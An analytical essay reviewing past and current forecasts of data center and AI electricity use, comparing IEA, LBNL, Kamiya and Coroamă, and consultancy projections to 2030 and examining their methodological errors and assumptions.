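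In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid would be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. Kamiya and Coroamă compare this with the almost 2% of US electricity that data centers used in 2008, and the think tank ITIF (2020) compares it with LBNL's figure of 1.8% for 2014. Both comparisons are a little unfair, since Huber and Mills also counted personal computers and other equipment, but these could not plausibly have made up the difference. In *The Cloud Begins with Coal* (2013), Mills again argued that existing estimates were too low and that growth would speed up.

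Koomey and colleagues published a rebuttal in 2004, but their own estimate of the electricity needed to send data over the internet, 136 kWh per gigabyte, also proved far too high. In 2011, Baliga and colleagues estimated 0.0064 kWh, about 20,000 times less. Kamiya and Coroamă attribute roughly a factor of ten to real improvements over those seven years. *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission* (2017) similarly reports that electricity per gigabyte halved about every two years, which is a factor of eleven over seven years. The remaining factor of about 2,000 came from differences in method. The two teams included different equipment and made different assumptions, and their approaches biased Koomey's estimate upward and Baliga's downward.

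### Do lower estimates prove right?

Kamiya and Coroamă conclude from these episodes that the lower, more conservative estimates were closer to the truth, although they expect AI to bring real growth. But favoring lower projections has already failed as a rule for choosing between them. Mytton and Ashtine report that Masanet's group projected about 210 TWh for 2023. Kamiya and Coroamă themselves estimate 300–380 TWh for that year. In 2020 the International Telecommunication Union projected 411 TWh for 2030, but the IEA estimates that the world passed that level in 2024. Andrae's 2020 paper projected 204 TWh for 2025 in the best case and 412 TWh in the expected case, which is still 15% below the IEA's figure of 485 TWh.

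Masanet's group assumed that current trends would continue. Belkhir and Elmeligi had made the same kind of mistake with a steep trend instead of a flat one.

Andrae's projection of 974 TWh for 2030 looks much better, since the IEA's base case is around 945 TWh, but this agreement is weak evidence for his model. Andrae expected traffic to grow faster than efficiency, while the IEA's projection depends heavily on the spread of AI servers, which can do a lot of computing while sending users very little data. His formula also gives the same total if traffic is half as high and electricity per gigabyte is twice as high, so a correct total would not show that either input was right.

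A close match was also fairly likely by chance, because between 2015 and 2020 Andrae published figures for 2030 ranging from 146 to 8,253 TWh. Two of his papers from 2019 give similar figures for 2025, at 412 and 429 TWh, but give 974 and 1,929 TWh for 2030. If companies bought half as many AI servers as the IEA expects, the IEA could recalculate its projection, but a model based on traffic would give almost the same answer as before.

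## AI-driven projections to 2030

Most forecasts of AI's electricity use start from the number of accelerators that manufacturers will ship and the power each one draws. This is a much better basis than internet traffic, but forecasters can still confuse the accelerators made in one year with all those in operation.

### One year's chips mistaken for the total

In October 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries published one of the first global estimates of AI's electricity use, based on sales by the chipmaker Nvidia. He calculated that the chips Nvidia made in 2023 could use 5.7–8.9 TWh a year, and that those it would make in 2027 could use 85–134 TWh a year. Each figure covers only one year's production, so AI's total use would also include chips from earlier years that are still running.

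Kamiya and Coroamă think the IEA probably mistook de Vries's yearly additions for totals when it projected in 2024 that AI would use 90 TWh in 2026. They found the same mistake in a 2024 article in *Nature*.

To get totals from de Vries's figures, Kamiya and Coroamă assumed that the yearly addition would grow by the same amount each year. Chips made from 2023 to 2027 would then use 228–357 TWh in 2027, and older chips would add about 8 TWh, for a total of 236–365 TWh. The same calculation gives about 150–230 TWh for 2026, around twice the IEA's projection. If the yearly addition instead grew by a constant percentage, it would almost double every year, and the total for 2027 would be only about 175–270 TWh.

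De Vries assumed that every chip would run at full load all year, which overstates electricity use, but he left out other manufacturers' chips and chips already in use, which understates it.

Analysts disagree on which hardware counts as AI. Some include only Nvidia's chips, some add those of other makers, and some add a share of the ordinary processors that run AI models. Most estimates of AI's electricity use in 2023 fall between 10 and 50 TWh, but the research firm Gartner estimated 195 TWh without disclosing its method. For 2030, projections range from about 200 TWh (Goldman Sachs) to 880 TWh (the highest of Schneider Electric's four scenarios).

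### A ceiling based on cost

To judge which of these projections were plausible, Kamiya and Coroamă calculated what the chips would cost. Using 100 TWh in a year takes an average power of 11.4 GW. Nvidia's B200 chip has a maximum power of about 1 kW, so 11.4 million of them would have to run at full power all year. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $340 billion.

The US government announced a target of $500 billion in AI investment over five years. If companies spent all of it on chips, those chips would use 146 TWh a year. Kamiya and Coroamă assumed that the United States had about half of the world's AI computing, so they doubled these figures to roughly $1 trillion and 300 TWh worldwide in 2030. Reaching the 700–900 TWh in other projections would require more than $2 trillion for chips alone. They considered that unrealistic and projected 200–400 TWh.

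The two reviewers called their assumptions conservative because real chips do not run at full power all year, so companies would need to buy more of them. But they also left out the electricity used by the rest of the server, the network and the cooling system. Including it would raise the estimate of how much electricity use a given amount of spending could support. Their projection was also well below SemiAnalysis's base case of 650 TWh in 2028, although they described that firm's AI study as very robust.

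Spending has since grown far faster than the reviewers expected. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected a further 75% rise in 2026. That would total over $1.1 trillion in two years, more than the reviewers had assumed for the whole world up to 2030. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. Five years of data center sales at that rate would exceed $2 trillion for Nvidia alone.

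Cost therefore no longer rules out 700–900 TWh. But high spending does not show that AI will use that much, because the amount of electricity used per dollar invested varies. Capital expenditure also pays for buildings, power equipment and conventional servers, and Nvidia's revenue includes more than chip sales. Prices can rise without an increase in power use, and chips can sit in storage until a building has electricity.

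If the five companies keep spending $700 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, and half of it buys accelerators at the reviewers' price, those chips would use about 510 TWh a year at full power. Smith and colleagues assume, however, that an AI server averages about 30% of its rated power when answering users' requests (inference) and 60% when training models. The chips would then use roughly 150–310 TWh a year, before counting cooling, other server components and other companies' purchases. Much of the uncertainty is in the share of rated power that servers use, which is not included in financial reports.

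### The total for 2030

Kamiya and Coroamă projected that all data centers would use 600–800 TWh in 2030. They extended the annual growth rates of 8–13% that they had found for 2018 to 2023. This method, temporal proxy extrapolation, is the one they grade lowest. Their list of poor practices includes extending growth rates more than five years beyond the baseline data, and they extended these by seven.

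The projected range is also narrower than its inputs justify. It is roughly what the middle of the 2023 estimate, 340 TWh, gives with growth of 8% and 13% a year. Applying the lower rate to the low end of that estimate, 300 TWh, and the higher rate to the high end, 380 TWh, gives about 510–890 TWh in 2030. Another case, in which AI drives growth of 20% a year, gave 1,100–1,400 TWh.

Electricity use in 2025 was already near the top of their main projection's range. The IEA's figure of 485 TWh is 17% higher than in 2024 and implies growth of about 19% a year from 340 TWh in 2023. Some of that growth may come from comparing two different methods, since a 2023 figure of 380 TWh growing at 13% a year would also have reached 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's own series shows a smaller acceleration. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports the agency's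 average growth figure for the previous five years as 12%.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* projected that data centers would use 515 TWh in 2030, with a range of 405–685 TWh, but did not disclose its method. By April 2025, the agency had raised its projection to 945 TWh (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025), far above the top of the earlier range. A year later, it projected 950 TWh.

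Reports on the *World Energy Outlook 2026* give a slightly higher figure. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts it at roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario, which covers policies that governments have firmly developed, including those not yet in force. Kitson (2026) gives the same number in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, notes that the outlook's main scenarios changed little from the previous year, and some of the increase from 950 TWh may be rounding.

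The table shows how fast use would have to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to reach each projection:

| Projection | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Growth needed per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2024 | 515 | 1% |
| Kamiya and Coroamă, past growth continues | 600–800 | 4–11% |
| IEA, April 2025 | 945 | 14% |
| IEA, April 2026 | 950 | 14% |
| IEA, November 2026 | about 1,000 | 16% |
| Kamiya and Coroamă, 20% growth | 1,100–1,400 | 18–24% |

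If data center electricity use kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030. Growth would now have to slow sharply to match Kamiya and Coroamă's main projection, and slow a little to match even the IEA's projections.

### What drives the US projection

LBNL's June 2026 update shows how much each assumption matters. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%. They then changed the assumptions in turn:

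| Change from the reference case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer accelerators shipped | 578 | −11% |
| 15% more custom chips shipped | 664 | +2% |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| Idle power and utilization of inference servers both 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +21% |
| All changes that lower use | 521 | −20% |
| All changes that raise use | 843 | +30% |

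The two combined cases also vary how busy training servers are, and the higher case extends the accelerators' life to five and a half years.

Smith and colleagues hold purchases constant, so a shorter chip lifetime means fewer chips are running at any time, which lowers their estimate of total electricity use. If companies bought more chips to replace worn-out ones, the reduction would be smaller.

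Idle power and utilization have the largest effect, and Smith and colleagues changed them together. The formula for average power shows what each contributes. In the reference case, an inference server averages 30% of its rated power. Raising only its utilization increases this to 35%, raising only its idle power increases it to 38%, and raising both increases it to 42%. Idle power has the larger effect because these servers are idle most of the time.

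The update's range of 521–843 TWh is too narrow at the top, given how few measurements exist. Its highest case assumes 30% utilization for inference, below the 40% that the LBNL team assumed in 2024. The range also leaves out the 50% idle power that some experts suggested, which alone would raise an inference server's average power to 54% at 20% utilization.

Shipment forecasts are unstable too. Between successive editions, the market research firm IDC cut its forecast of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while its revenue forecast rose substantially. It now expects companies to buy fewer but more powerful and expensive chips. Analysts can see orders only six months to two years ahead, so shipment forecasts for the years near the end of the decade are largely guesswork.

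The location of custom chips, which firms such as Google and Amazon design for their own use, is also uncertain. IDC estimates only worldwide shipments of these chips, and Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States, although Google also rents out its chips in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. In their results, adding 15% more custom chips raises the total by 15 TWh, which suggests that all the custom chips together account for roughly 100 TWh. If a quarter of them were abroad, US use would be about 25 TWh lower than they estimate.

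In the reference case, AI servers use 55% of the total, or about 357 TWh. Cooling them would bring this to about 405 TWh at the efficiency Smith and colleagues expect for AI sites. The United States alone would then use as much electricity for AI as the top of Kamiya and Coroamă's range for the whole world. If the United States has half of the world's AI computing, the global figure would be around 800 TWh, in the middle of the range Kamiya and Coroamă called unrealistic. But doubling the US figure probably overstates the global total, because the US figure already includes custom chips installed abroad.

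### Why the IEA expected less for the United States

In 2025 the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, roughly 220 TWh less than in LBNL's reference case. The two teams used broadly similar methods, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about server and accelerator shipments. The IEA published its projection in early 2025, while LBNL used shipment data available up to late that year, by which time forecasts of total server shipments had risen. LBNL's new figure for 2028 is 20% higher than the one in its 2024 report.

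LBNL's treatment of custom chips may explain part of the gap, but even moving all those chips abroad would close less than half the gap. Smith and colleagues also do not model shortages of grid power or equipment that could keep companies from using the machines they plan to buy.

The two organizations' projections are hard to reconcile. Either US use will fall short of LBNL's reference case, or the IEA's global projection is too low. LBNL's growth rate implies that US data centers used about 234 TWh in 2025, which leaves around 250 TWh of the IEA's global total for the rest of the world. If use in 2030 reaches 649 TWh in the United States and 950–1,000 TWh worldwide, other countries can add only 50–100 TWh. But the IEA expected China alone to add 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Replacing the US figure in the IEA's 2025 projection with LBNL's would raise the global total for 2030 from 945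 to about 1,165 TWh.

Consultancies have revised their US forecasts even more sharply. Kamiya and Coroamă report that McKinsey's forecast of capacity in 2030 rose from 35 GW in January 2023 to more than 80 GW in September 2024. BCG raised its forecast from 335–390 TWh to 800–1,050 TWh in nine months. BCG's total is high partly because it assumes that data centers run at 85–87% of capacity. At 50%, the same capacity would use about 465–610 TWh.

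McKinsey's forecast of 606 TWh is close to LBNL's 649 TWh partly by coincidence, because McKinsey assumed much less capacity running at a much higher load. The two organizations may define capacity differently, but a utility planning new connections would reach very different conclusions depending on which forecast it used.

### Will bottlenecks limit growth?

The IEA kept its projection near 950 TWh despite the surge in investment because it expects shortages to hold back construction. Data centers are waiting for grid connections, gas turbines and transformers. The agency expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Local opposition is also growing. Companies can no longer pay for all the construction from their own balance sheets, so a loss of investor confidence could slow it further.

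The latest data give this argument some support. Growth in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projections, even though companies spent more than $400 billion, but a single year is a weak test of a forecast for 2030. The agency also expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% recorded in 2025, so the projection depends on AI growth slowing.

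Some developers are trying to bypass the grid by generating their own power. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of gas generation at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the planned US projects had begun clearing land or building, and turbines are scarce, so on-site generation is unlikely to remove the grid bottleneck soon.

Bottlenecks limit the number of new machines more than they limit the electricity each machine uses. For example, LBNL's case with busier inference servers and higher idle power adds 133 TWh without any new equipment. When chips are scarce, operators have a reason to run the ones they have harder.

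More efficient AI may not stop data center electricity use from growing. The IEA finds that electricity use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer. While computing capacity is scarce, operators can use efficiency gains to serve more requests with the same chips instead of switching some off.

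The shortages make it unlikely that use in 2030 will be several times the IEA's projection, because companies can't complete enough buildings and power connections in four years. They are much weaker evidence against a total of 1,100 or 1,200 TWh, because operators could approach that level partly by using planned equipment more heavily. A fall in investment could leave the total below 950 TWh. The IEA sees more room for higher use after 2030, when new factories and power equipment could ease the shortages.
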